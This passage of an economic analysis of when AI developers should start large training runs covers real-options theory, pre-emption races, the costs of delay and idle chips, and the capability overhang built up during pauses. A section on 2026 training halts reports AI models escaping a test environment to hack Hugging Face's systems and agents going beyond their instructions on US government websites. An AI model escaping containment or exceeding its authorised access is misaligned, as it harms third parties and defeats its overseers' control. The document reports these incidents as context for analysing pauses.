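If the new chips are 2.5 times as good and arrive in six months, waiting gives more compute when the deadline is more than ten months away. With a deadline in 12 months, the developer gets 25% more by waiting (2.5 × 6 = 15 months of computation on today's chips, against 12). With a deadline in eight months, it gets 37.5% less. If the new chips are only 1.5 times as good, waiting gives more compute only when the deadline is more than 18 months away.

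Spending half the budget now and half later gives the average of what spending it all on either date would give, so it can't beat the better date. For the same reason, Epoch AI thinks being able to move a run onto new chips doesn't matter when the budget is fixed. It expects chip generations to occasionally shift the best run length by a few months, but not to change its main conclusions.

An uncertain release date can make waiting more attractive. Suppose the deadline is nine months away and the chips, again 2.5 times as good, will certainly arrive in six. The developer should start now, because that gives it 9 months' worth of computation on the old chips, while waiting gives it the equivalent of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. Now suppose the chips are equally likely to arrive in three months or in nine, so the average is still six. The developer can wait three months and then decide. If the chips have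 arrived, it gets 2.5 × 6 = 15 months' worth. If they haven't, it buys the old ones and gets 6. The average is 10.5, so waiting is now the better choice, though the developer has an even chance of getting a third less than if it had started immediately.

The release could also come at any moment, with a constant probability of λ per year. Waiting one more day then costs a day of computation and brings a probability of λ/365 that the remaining time L becomes k times as productive. The developer should wait as long as

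L > 1/(λ(k − 1)).

This is the 1/g rule with the average growth rate λ(k − 1) in place of g. If the chips are 2.5 times as good and arrive after six months on average (λ = 2), the limit is four months. If they were certain to arrive in exactly six months, it would be ten. The limit is lower when the date is uncertain because the chips might arrive tomorrow, and if they don't, it is still possible to stop waiting.

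Chip makers don't release products at random, however. Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes (2010), in *Optimal Technology Adoption when the Arrival Rate of New Technologies Changes*, let the probability of a new release depend on the time since the last one. They are particularly interested in the case where that probability is zero for a while after a release, as with a music player whose maker has just brought out a new version. A buyer loses nothing by buying right after a release, but has more reason to wait as the next one approaches. AI developers are in much the same position, because manufacturers release chips in generations and announce them well ahead.

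### Models of technology adoption

A firm adopting a new technology often doesn't know when a better one will appear or how much better it will be. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) studied a firm that faces both uncertainties and can't undo its choice. The firm adopts once the best available technology passes a threshold. Hoppe's survey of this literature, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), reports that a firm that can adopt only once should wait for a better technology than the ordinary comparison of value and cost would require. Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that the same holds for a firm that can switch technologies a limited number of times.

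In all these models, waiting also becomes more attractive when innovations are larger or more frequent. In a 1984 model by Balcer and Lippman, news of a discovery alone can lead a firm to put off buying technology that is already on sale and whose value it knows exactly.

Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, consider a whole sequence of innovations and assume that a firm which adopts one of them learns to make better use of the next. Depending on the circumstances, it may be best to

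- buy every innovation as it appears;
- skip one and buy a later one;
- buy early and keep the old technology; or
- wait for the next innovation and then buy the previous one at a discount.

The learning effect can make it sensible to buy something that will soon be out of date. AI developers learn from each large run how to conduct the next, so a developer that skips a generation saves the cost of the run but misses what it would have learned from it.

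The best time to adopt a technology also depends on how innovations are spaced. In the model in *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress* (Roche, 2007), it is never best to adopt a record-breaking technology on the day it appears, because research has just reached a new high and is likely to go higher soon. The firm should wait until research has fallen some way below the record, when another improvement is less likely to come soon. By contrast, the best time to buy the music player in Hagspiel and colleagues' example is the day of its release. Roche's advice suits advances that come in bursts, as algorithmic discoveries might if one prompts others, while the model of Hagspiel and colleagues is a better fit for chips released on a regular schedule.

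Firms in other industries have waited a long time to adopt new technology. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no large American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. Hoppe cites Doraszelski's explanation that firms were waiting for engineers to improve the furnace. The delay is consistent with the theory, but it could also have other causes, such as the skills workers had built up on the old equipment.

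### What a developer commits to a training run

No published real-options model appears to have been fitted to the costs and revenues of frontier AI developers, so applying these results to training runs is an inference. Some recent economic models address related questions. *AI for AI* (2026) calculates when to add power capacity for data centres, and finds that investment is worthwhile mainly when supply is scarce and demand is high. *Power Couple?* (2026) models how capable a system a developer should build given the cost and supply of energy. Neither addresses when to start a training run.

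The theory applies only if the investment is costly to reverse. A developer that owns its chips still has them after a run, but it can't recover the chip time. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values an hour on an H100 at its spot-market price of $2.40, because an owner with no better use for the chip could rent it out. At that price, 100,000 chips running for 100 days cost $576 million, or $5.76 million a day. A developer that stops after 30 days has lost about $173 million and can still use or rent out the chips for the other 70 days. The spot price may overstate what the developer would get, because renting out 100,000 chips at once could push the price down.

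Buying chips is harder to reverse than starting a training run. Pindyck lists computers among the goods that sell for well below their purchase price even when new. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, computing hardware loses value much faster than other capital because it breaks down and becomes obsolete. The real-options rule therefore applies more strongly when a company orders a data centre than when it schedules a run on chips it already owns. Much of what goes into a run, such as datasets and training software, also remains useful if the run fails.

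The theory also requires that the firm can choose when to start. A developer can usually postpone a run, but it may not be able to buy everything it needs when it decides to go ahead. GATE includes costs that rise disproportionately when a developer expands computing capacity quickly, because of bottlenecks in production and supply. A developer that waits for the ideal moment and then orders 100,000 new chips may have to pay extra or wait again.

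The formula's inputs are also hard to estimate. To calculate a trigger value, a developer would need to know how the value of a finished model tends to change while the run is on hold, and how widely it fluctuates. In the examples above, changing the drift from 5% to −50% lowered the trigger value from 2.8 to 1.15. A new model can lose value quickly once competitors offer something similar, which suggests that the lower trigger value is closer for a run that would produce a marketable model today. The higher one may suit a speculative run with no obvious rival.

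Waiting helps only if the uncertainty resolves in the meantime. In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm can observe changes in the project's value just by waiting. A developer can learn the price of next year's chips in the same way, but it can't find out whether a new design works at 10²⁷ FLOP unless somebody does some training.

### Trial runs, checkpoints and the right to abandon

Smit and Ankum point out that a pilot project is valuable less for the income it brings than for the option to invest in what follows. Likewise, a small model that nobody will use may be worth training because it shows developers whether a large one would succeed before they commit to it.

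Suppose that a run uses $100 million of chip time. Its result is worth $220 million if a new method works and $20 million if it doesn't, and both are equally likely. A developer that has to complete the run can expect to gain $20 million, since the average result is worth $120 million. It does much better if it can find out early whether the method works:

| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Complete the run whatever happens | $20 million |
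| Start now and stop after a fifth of the run if the method is failing | $50 million |
| Do a $5 million trial that always gives the right answer, then decide | $55 million |
| Do a $5 million trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time, then decide | $35 million |

In the second row, the developer always spends $20 million. Half the time it then spends another $80 million and gets a result worth $220 million, and half the time it abandons the run. Its expected gain is therefore 0.5 × (220 − 80) − 20 = $50 million. The trials work the same way, except that the developer decides before starting the large run.

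In this example, the right to abandon the run gives the developer most of the benefit of a perfect trial without delaying the run. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, make this right more valuable because a developer that changes course may lose a few days of work instead of the whole run. The developer can then make a series of smaller decisions instead of a single $100 million one, each time comparing the remaining cost with what it now expects to gain. This weakens the case for waiting to start, because the first step commits the developer to only a small part of the spending.

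Trials are less useful when results from small runs don't carry over to large ones. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, most of the savings appear only at large scale, so a small trial could lead a developer to reject the method. In the table, cutting the trial's accuracy to 80% makes the trial a worse option than starting the run and watching for failure.

Hoppe's survey covers models in which a firm must pay for evidence about a new technology. In a 1985 model by McCardle, the firm keeps gathering evidence while its estimate of the technology's profitability lies between two thresholds. It adopts the technology if the estimate rises above the upper threshold and permanently rejects it if the estimate falls below the lower one, so a series of misleading results can make it give up on a profitable technology. Jensen found that firms that are better at gathering information should demand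 stronger evidence before adopting, and so tend to adopt later. By that logic, a developer with good methods for predicting the results of large training runs from small ones has more reason to keep testing before it commits.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies that adopt AI rather than train it. Today, a firm can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. One period later, it sees how far AI has progressed, and if it piloted or waited, it then decides whether to deploy.

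A firm's income from AI in each period is its skill at using AI multiplied by the level of the technology. In Tewari's numerical example, the firm starts with a skill of 0.8, the technology starts at 1 and full deployment costs 2. A firm that deploys now earns income immediately and raises its skill by 0.2, but its system captures only part of the later improvement in AI. Tewari calls this part the system's modularity. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but raises skill by 0.4. Waiting is free but doesn't raise skill.

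A firm that waited will deploy in the second period only if the technology has reached at least 2.5, because 0.8 × 2.5 just covers the cost of 2. After a pilot, the firm's skill is 1.2 and a level of 1.67 is enough. Tewari calculates the value of each choice for different assumptions about progress and modularity:

| Expected level of AI | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
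| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When a system captures little of the later improvement, faster expected progress makes deploying now less attractive relative to a pilot. In the rows with a 20% share, the pilot's lead grows from 0.22 to 0.71 as the expected level of AI rises from 1.8 to 2.4. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox" because the same progress makes AI more valuable and gives firms a reason to delay committing to it. When a system captures most of the improvement, deploying now beats the pilot.

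Greater uncertainty about progress also raises the value of pilots and of waiting, but not the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average level AI reaches. Even then, a pilot beats waiting only if the skill it builds adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. An impressive demonstration that teaches the firm nothing it can use with the next model is worse than waiting.

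Tewari chose the figures to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI companies, and discloses possible personal holdings whose value the paper's themes could affect. But the main results follow from the model's assumptions, so readers can check them without relying on Tewari's judgement of the market. The model treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay, which makes early deployment more attractive.

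An AI developer has three roughly similar choices: start a large run, do small experiments or hold off. Modularity would correspond to the share of later improvements that the developer can add after pretraining has begun, through new data or more reinforcement learning. An early start gives up less when that share is large. If it is small, Tewari's argument would favour experimenting now and starting the large run later.

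Frontier developers differ from Tewari's firms in that they produce much of AI progress themselves, partly by learning from their own large runs. Tewari's firms take that progress as given, and a company that waits a year can buy a better model that somebody else has trained. If several frontier developers postponed their large runs at once, the methods they were waiting for might arrive later too.

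## How rivals and idle chips push developers to start early

If only one developer waits, progress continues elsewhere, so the chips and methods it is waiting for still arrive, but a rival may release a better model in the meantime. The chips it already owns also lose value whether or not they are training anything. Both are reasons to start earlier than the 1/g rule or real options theory would imply.

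### A race between two firms

Pre-emption means that a firm invests earlier than it would without rivals, to keep a rival from investing first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) gives the standard model, building on work by Reinganum. In the model, two identical firms can each pay once for a new technology, at a cost k that falls over time. The first to invest takes business from the other until the other also invests.

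Suppose that two AI developers could each build a cluster and train a new kind of model for $40 billion today. The cost falls at a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. The yearly profits, which are invented for this example, depend on who has invested:

| Period | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before either invests | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| After only the leader invests | $8 billion | $3 billion |
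| After both invest | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Once the leader has invested, the follower can raise its profit by $2 billion a year by investing too. Waiting saves it 40% of the current cost per year, through interest saved and the fall in cost. It should therefore invest when that saving drops to $2 billion a year, which happens when the cost reaches $5 billion, 6.9 years from now. A firm that was certain of going first would gain $4 billion a year, so it would invest when the cost reached $10 billion, after 4.6 years. A single firm with no rival would choose the same date if its profit also rose from $4 billion to $8 billion.

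But neither firm can be certain of going first. Let L(T) and F(T) be the present values of the leader's and the follower's profits, minus what each pays for the technology, when the first investment happens at time T. The two firms earn the same before T and again after the follower invests at T₂, so the difference is

L(T) − F(T) = (P_L − P_F)/r × (e^(−rT) − e^(−rT₂)) − k(T)e^(−rT) + k(T₂)e^(−rT₂),

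where r is the interest rate and P_L and P_F are the two firms' yearly profits while only the leader has invested. The first term is the extra profit from leading, and the other two are the extra cost of paying early.

At 4.6 years, leading is worth $2.7 billion more than following. If one firm plans to invest then, the other gains by investing a week earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. Each firm has this incentive to move first until the date is pushed back to the earliest point at which leading and following are worth the same (L = F). In the example, that date is 1.9 years from now, when the technology still costs $22.9 billion.

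Both firms are willing to invest at that point, but only one does, and the other still waits until 6.9 years have passed. The threat of pre-emption brings forward only the first investment, by 2.8 years, and more than doubles its cost. Each firm ends up with a present value of $39.2 billion. If they could have committed to their dates in advance, the leader would have had $43.9 billion and the follower $41.2 billion. Both would have been better off, at $40 billion, if the technology had never existed.

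Fudenberg and Tirole show that leading and following need not be equally profitable when there are more than two firms. Several companies train frontier models, so the leader might keep some of the benefit of going first.

### Racing for an uncertain prize

The same threat weakens the case for waiting under uncertainty. Weeds (2000) points out in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* that if the first firm to invest gets everything, two identical firms would invest as soon as the project was worth slightly more than it cost. In the main example of the previous section, the trigger value would fall from 2.8 to 1, returning the firm to the ordinary rule that real-options theory was meant to correct.

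Weeds's own model is less extreme, because starting first does not guarantee winning. Two firms can each pay for a research project that has a constant chance of success per year, and the first to succeed gets a patent whose value changes unpredictably. A rival's head start makes the second firm's project worth less, because the rival may win, and this is a reason to hold off. It also makes the option to wait worth less, because the patent may be gone by the time the firm decides, and this is a reason to start sooner.

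The two effects can nearly cancel out. With the figures from the main example and a success rate of 0.2 a year for each project, a firm with no rival should start when the patent is worth 4.1 times the cost of the research, compared with 4.4 times for a firm whose rival has already started.

Pre-emption matters most where uncertainty is greatest. The value at which a firm without rivals will invest rises without limit as uncertainty grows, but *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) shows that this trigger has an upper bound for a leader that fears pre-emption. A developer can therefore be very unsure what its next model will be worth and still have little reason to wait.

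### When firms wait for each other

If going first brings only a small advantage, the race may never begin. In the two-developer example, suppose the leader's profit is $7 billion instead of $8 billion. If both firms wait 9.2 years and invest together, each gets about $43.0 billion, while the most either could get by investing earlier than the other is $42.9 billion. Waiting together is therefore a stable outcome, though it requires each firm to trust the other to keep waiting.

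Weeds finds a similar outcome in research races. Each firm knows that its rival will respond quickly once the race starts, so both delay starting, sometimes longer than they would if they cooperated. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one starts to sprint.

Cheap copying has a stronger effect. Return to the original profits, but let the second firm copy the leader's technology for $2 billion:

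| Circumstances | First investment | Cost of leading by then |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can commit to dates in advance, no copying | 4.6 years | $10.0 billion |
| Firms can't commit, no copying | 1.9 years | $22.9 billion |
| Firms can't commit, copying possible after a year | 6.0 years | $6.6 billion |
| Firms can't commit, copying possible at once | 9.2 years or later | $2.5 billion or less |

The firms still race when copying takes a year, but they start much later, and if copying is immediate, each would rather go second. AI developers can copy each other fairly cheaply by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic also have more reason to go first.

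A follower can also learn from the leader's mistakes. In Hoppe's own model, the first adoption shows both firms whether a technology works. The firms race if success is likely, but if it is unlikely enough, each prefers to let the other try first. A small fall in the probability of success can turn a race into a waiting game and make both firms better off, because they no longer waste money on being early. High research costs can have the same effect.

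The evidence from other industries is mixed. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a newspaper was less likely to adopt offset presses if its only local competitor had closed, as we would expect if firms adopt early to pre-empt rivals. But Golder and Tellis looked at 50 product markets and found that late entrants did better on average and that almost half of the pioneers failed.

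### Models of the AI race

Recent models of the AI race add the risk of a disaster that would hurt every firm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. The chance of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped.

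If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the risk of disaster per year equals the percentage by which another year of progress would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

This reasoning can fail if news of a stop travels slowly, because a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival responds. When news is slow enough, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news does not always help, because each firm then loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a related delay, in which rivals can observe a firm's capabilities only some time after it has developed them.

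Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not delay the race, however large the catastrophe would be. In a simplified version of the model, the leader expects a payoff of V_L − pD and the follower expects V_F − pD, where p is the probability of a catastrophe and D is the loss each firm would suffer. Competition to go first moves the start earlier, to the date when these payoffs are equal. Because pD is subtracted from both, it does not affect that date.

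Tan's result depends on the rival pressing ahead even if the other firm waits. If one firm's restraint leads the other to wait, or if a more careful leader is less likely to cause a catastrophe, pD is no longer the same on both sides. Fudenberg and Koh allow one firm's restraint to influence the other, which is why the risk can stop the race in their model. Neither paper estimates how actual developers would respond.

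### What a late release costs

Sales of existing models give some idea of what a developer loses by being late. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

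In their regression, a frontier model's share falls at a continuous rate of 0.070 a week. If that decline depends on the calendar rather than on the model's age, a model released six weeks late misses the six weeks when its share would have been highest. Those weeks account for 1 − e^(−0.070 × 6), or about 34%, of the total share it would have had over its lifetime.

The loss of revenue is smaller, because the market was growing about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. The median frontier model still on sale after a year earned 8% less than at the start. If revenue is roughly constant over a year of sales, a six-week delay costs about 12% of the total. The true loss could be smaller still if the developer uses the time to improve the model, or if its customers can't switch as easily as those on OpenRouter. For translation tasks, models did not lose share.

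### The cost of idle chips

Progress in chips makes it worthwhile for buyers to wait, but it also reduces the value of the chips a developer already owns. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies write off AI chips over five or six years, and some investors dispute that the chips will stay useful that long.

Suppose that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion, including buildings and networking. The owner borrows the money at 8% and has a contract for 140 megawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour, which it must pay for even if it doesn't use the power. These assumptions give the following fixed costs:

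| Cost | Per day | Over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation over five years | $2.2 million | $92 million |
| Interest | $0.9 million | $37 million |
| Power contract | $0.2 million | $8 million |
| Total | $3.3 million | $137 million |

The owner pays all of this whether or not the chips run, so a delay doesn't add to the bill, but the owner loses the work the chips could have done. At the spot-market rate used earlier, $5.76 million a day, that work is worth $242 million over six weeks. If the developer can move 80% of the chips to other work of equal value, the loss falls to $48 million.

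Fixed payments can still affect the decision. A company that needs revenue from its next model to repay a loan may be unable to wait, even if waiting would be more profitable in the long run.

Straight-line depreciation also understates the cost of leaving new chips idle. If rents fall in line with improvements in price-performance, at a continuous rate of 0.40 a year, a chip earns about 5.2% of its five-year income in its first six weeks. Straight-line depreciation assigns only 2.3% of the chip's cost to those weeks. The difference would be smaller during a chip shortage, when old chips keep their value for longer.

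OpenAI could probably have found other work for many of its chips in 2026. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it was short of compute. Chips freed from training could have served those customers if OpenAI could reassign them quickly enough. Reassigning chips is easier to arrange for a delay planned months ahead than for a sudden two-week halt.

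### OpenAI's halted runs

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, both times after incidents. In July its models escaped from a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on that date. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

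OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It did estimate that the new monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks.

The second halt began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses. Three days later it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training had resumed by 23 October with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters,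 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*), so the halt lasted at most four weeks.

These halts show that a leading developer can stop important training runs for weeks and continue serving customers. They are much weaker evidence of how much a developer would lose by freely choosing to delay. Carrying on could have led to another incident, so OpenAI was weighing the losses from stopping against a possible disaster. The postponed release also makes it hard to tell how much of any lost business was due to the halt in training.

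### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

In mid-August, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

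OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause after it had ended, and Anthropic also seems to have disclosed its own only afterwards, so neither company could have used these announcements to match the other's pause promptly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such slow flow of information makes stopping unattractive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

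Anthropic's later delay, which postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, was planned. Amodei announced it on 30 November. He mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

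Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so its management presumably thought investors would accept it.

Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI may also have changed very little. OpenAI's two halts add up to about six weeks, though they affected different kinds of training. Anthropic's delay is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer slows down while its closest rival continues at full speed.

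A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between pretraining runs. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for their later training stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a delay that was only for show. Both could be right, since a company can really postpone a run while it has plenty of other work for the chips. In that case the delay would have cost Anthropic much less than $242 million for every 100,000 chips.

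## What builds up while large training runs are restricted

A developer that stops its large training runs can still buy chips, run experiments, collect data and improve the models it already has. The size of the overhang depends on how many of these activities continue, and on how much of the resulting improvement developers can use before the restriction ends.

Suppose that a rule stops only the largest runs and leaves everything else legal. Six inputs to training might then keep growing:

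| Input | If only large runs stop | Use during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | Improves as long as other demand pays for new designs | Only on newly bought chips |
| Installed chips | Grow as long as customers and investors pay for them | Research and serving customers |
| Money | Depends on revenue from existing models | Other research, or savings |
| Algorithms | Improve through small experiments, perhaps more slowly | Smaller models |
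| Data | Improves, but with fewer chances to test it at scale | Smaller models and later training stages |
| Later-stage training methods | Improve, unless the rule covers them too | Existing models, immediately |

Only gains that developers can't use during a restriction can cause a jump in capability when it ends. Developers can apply a better reinforcement learning method to an existing model within months, but they can't use a design that helps only in a run ten times larger until such runs are allowed.

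Developers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each task. *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, treats this as a substitute for training compute. If a model uses ι times as much computation per task, its capability rises as if its training compute had grown by a factor of ι^(1/m), with m between 1 and 2. Matching a training run 16 times as large would therefore take between 16 and 256 times as much computation on every task. The substitution works over a few orders of magnitude at most, so it can use up only part of an overhang early, and each task then takes much more computation.

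### A two-year pause

Better software makes every chip more useful, including those already installed, but better hardware improves only the chips that developers buy from then on. GATE includes this asymmetry, which affects how large a jump in capability a pause can store up.

In the earlier example of a two-year pause, price-performance grows by 1.35x a year, algorithms improve by 3x a year and spending per run stays constant. The 16-fold gain in effective compute assumes that the developer trains on new chips after the pause. If it trains on its old chips, the gain is only 3² = 9-fold. If half the cluster's cost is in old chips and half in new ones, the gain is about 13-fold.

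We can convert this to years of progress using the normal growth rate of effective compute. Suppose frontier runs use 4x as much compute each year and algorithms improve by 3x, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The pause then stores ln 16.4 / ln 12 ≈ 1.1 years of normal progress. The hardware gain alone, a factor of 1.8, equals only about a quarter of a year.

The pause lasts two years but stores little more than one because the calculation holds spending constant. Better chips account for only 1.35x of the normal fourfold growth in compute. The other 3x comes from larger budgets and longer runs. In general, a pause of D years stores

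Y = D × (ln h + ln a) / (ln c + ln a)

years of progress, where h is the yearly multiple for price-performance, a the one for algorithms and c the normal growth in compute per run. If developers would not have increased their spending anyway, c equals h and the pause stores everything. If budgets would have grown quickly, it stores less, unless the developers save the money and spend it on a larger run afterwards.

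### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The 3x rate comes from older research on pretraining. Ho and colleagues' newer estimate of 6x uses a capability scale that combines 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. They then credited algorithms with the improvement in frontier models that compute could not explain.

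The result depends heavily on which model family is used. Estimated progress is 5x a year for the original Llama models, 4x for Llama 2 and 20x for Llama 3.1. The full range is from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x.

The same analysis gives a more direct estimate of progress when training compute stops growing. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.30 of that would have come from algorithms even with compute fixed. Two years at that slower rate would equal about 1.1 years of normal progress, close to the result of the worked example, before counting any gain from better chips. Ho and colleagues report a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for the algorithmic gain, which gives 0.4 to 1.8 years.

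Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

- Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is 10x a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an AI safety research institute, finds 16x to 60x. It tracks the least compute that any developer has needed to reach a given level of capability.
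- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by a self-described non-expert, puts improvements in the core learning algorithm at only about 1.3x a year since 2018. It counts better data and changes to suit particular hardware separately.

The high figures are probably a poor guide to what would happen during a pause. A small model can improve quickly through distillation, but this mostly helps it catch up with models that already exist.

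The table below applies the formula to a two-year pause. Every row but the first uses the latest estimate of price-performance growth, 1.49x a year.

| Algorithms, per year | Normal growth in compute per run | Gain in effective compute | Progress stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (with price-performance at 1.35x) | 4x | 16-fold | 1.1 years |
| 2.1x | 4.8x | 10-fold | 1.0 years |
| 6x | 4.8x | 80-fold | 1.3 years |
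| 10x | 4.8x | 222-fold | 1.4 years |
| 6x | 1.6x | 80-fold | 1.9 years |

Faster algorithmic progress makes the overhang much larger as a multiple of effective compute but adds little to it in years, because progress would also have been faster without the pause. The normal growth rate of training compute matters more. The 4.8x figure is Epoch AI's trend for frontier models since 2020, and there is now some reason to think it overstates recent growth.

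### Kaplan's statement on training compute

On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. A commenter there points out that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

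This is a change from the previous decade. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported that better algorithms had contributed less than growth in compute.

GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023. If a typical frontier model in mid-2026 used 10²⁶, compute per run had grown by only about 1.6x a year, the rate assumed in the last row of the table. In that case, developers were getting most of their progress without using much more compute on each run, and nearly all of that progress could build up during a pause that leaves other research alone. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies and leaves out larger runs such as Grok 3. The true rate is probably somewhere between 1.6x and 4.8x.

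By Kaplan's figures, a ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of this year's Claude models, and their developers would have used the better algorithms straight away instead of storing them. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that enforcement gets harder as algorithms improve, because a developer can train an equally dangerous model with less compute, and eventually on clusters too small to monitor.

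Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute used to train a model doesn't include the experiments that led to it, so a developer whose final run was small may have needed many chips.

### Algorithms that need large runs

All the figures in the table assume that algorithms improve as fast during the pause as before it. Progress may be slower than that, because some methods bring large gains only in large runs.

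The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. They trained small models of both kinds, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

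A second change that matters more at larger scale was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and optimisers, together brought less than a tenfold gain.

Growth in compute can therefore look like progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained ever larger models with one unchanging design, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress stops when training runs stop growing.

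At a scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress the study covered might amount to only a 20-fold gain, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 scale. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 37% of the larger one. If algorithms improved at 37% of their normal speed during a two-year pause, the pause would store 0.6 years of progress instead of the 1.3 in the third row of the table.

This is a pessimistic case. Anson Ho notes that the study's conclusions apply to runs about five orders of magnitude larger than its experiments. Ho also thinks that recent gains, which came without much growth in training compute, are easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

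Davidson argues that the correction is small if companies compare each year's methods with the previous year's rather than with a decade-old design. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵. Last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3x. But at the old scale of 10²⁵, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the measured gain came from the larger run. Removing that quarter would reduce the stored progress from 1.3 years to about 1.0.

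### Whether researchers could still discover new methods

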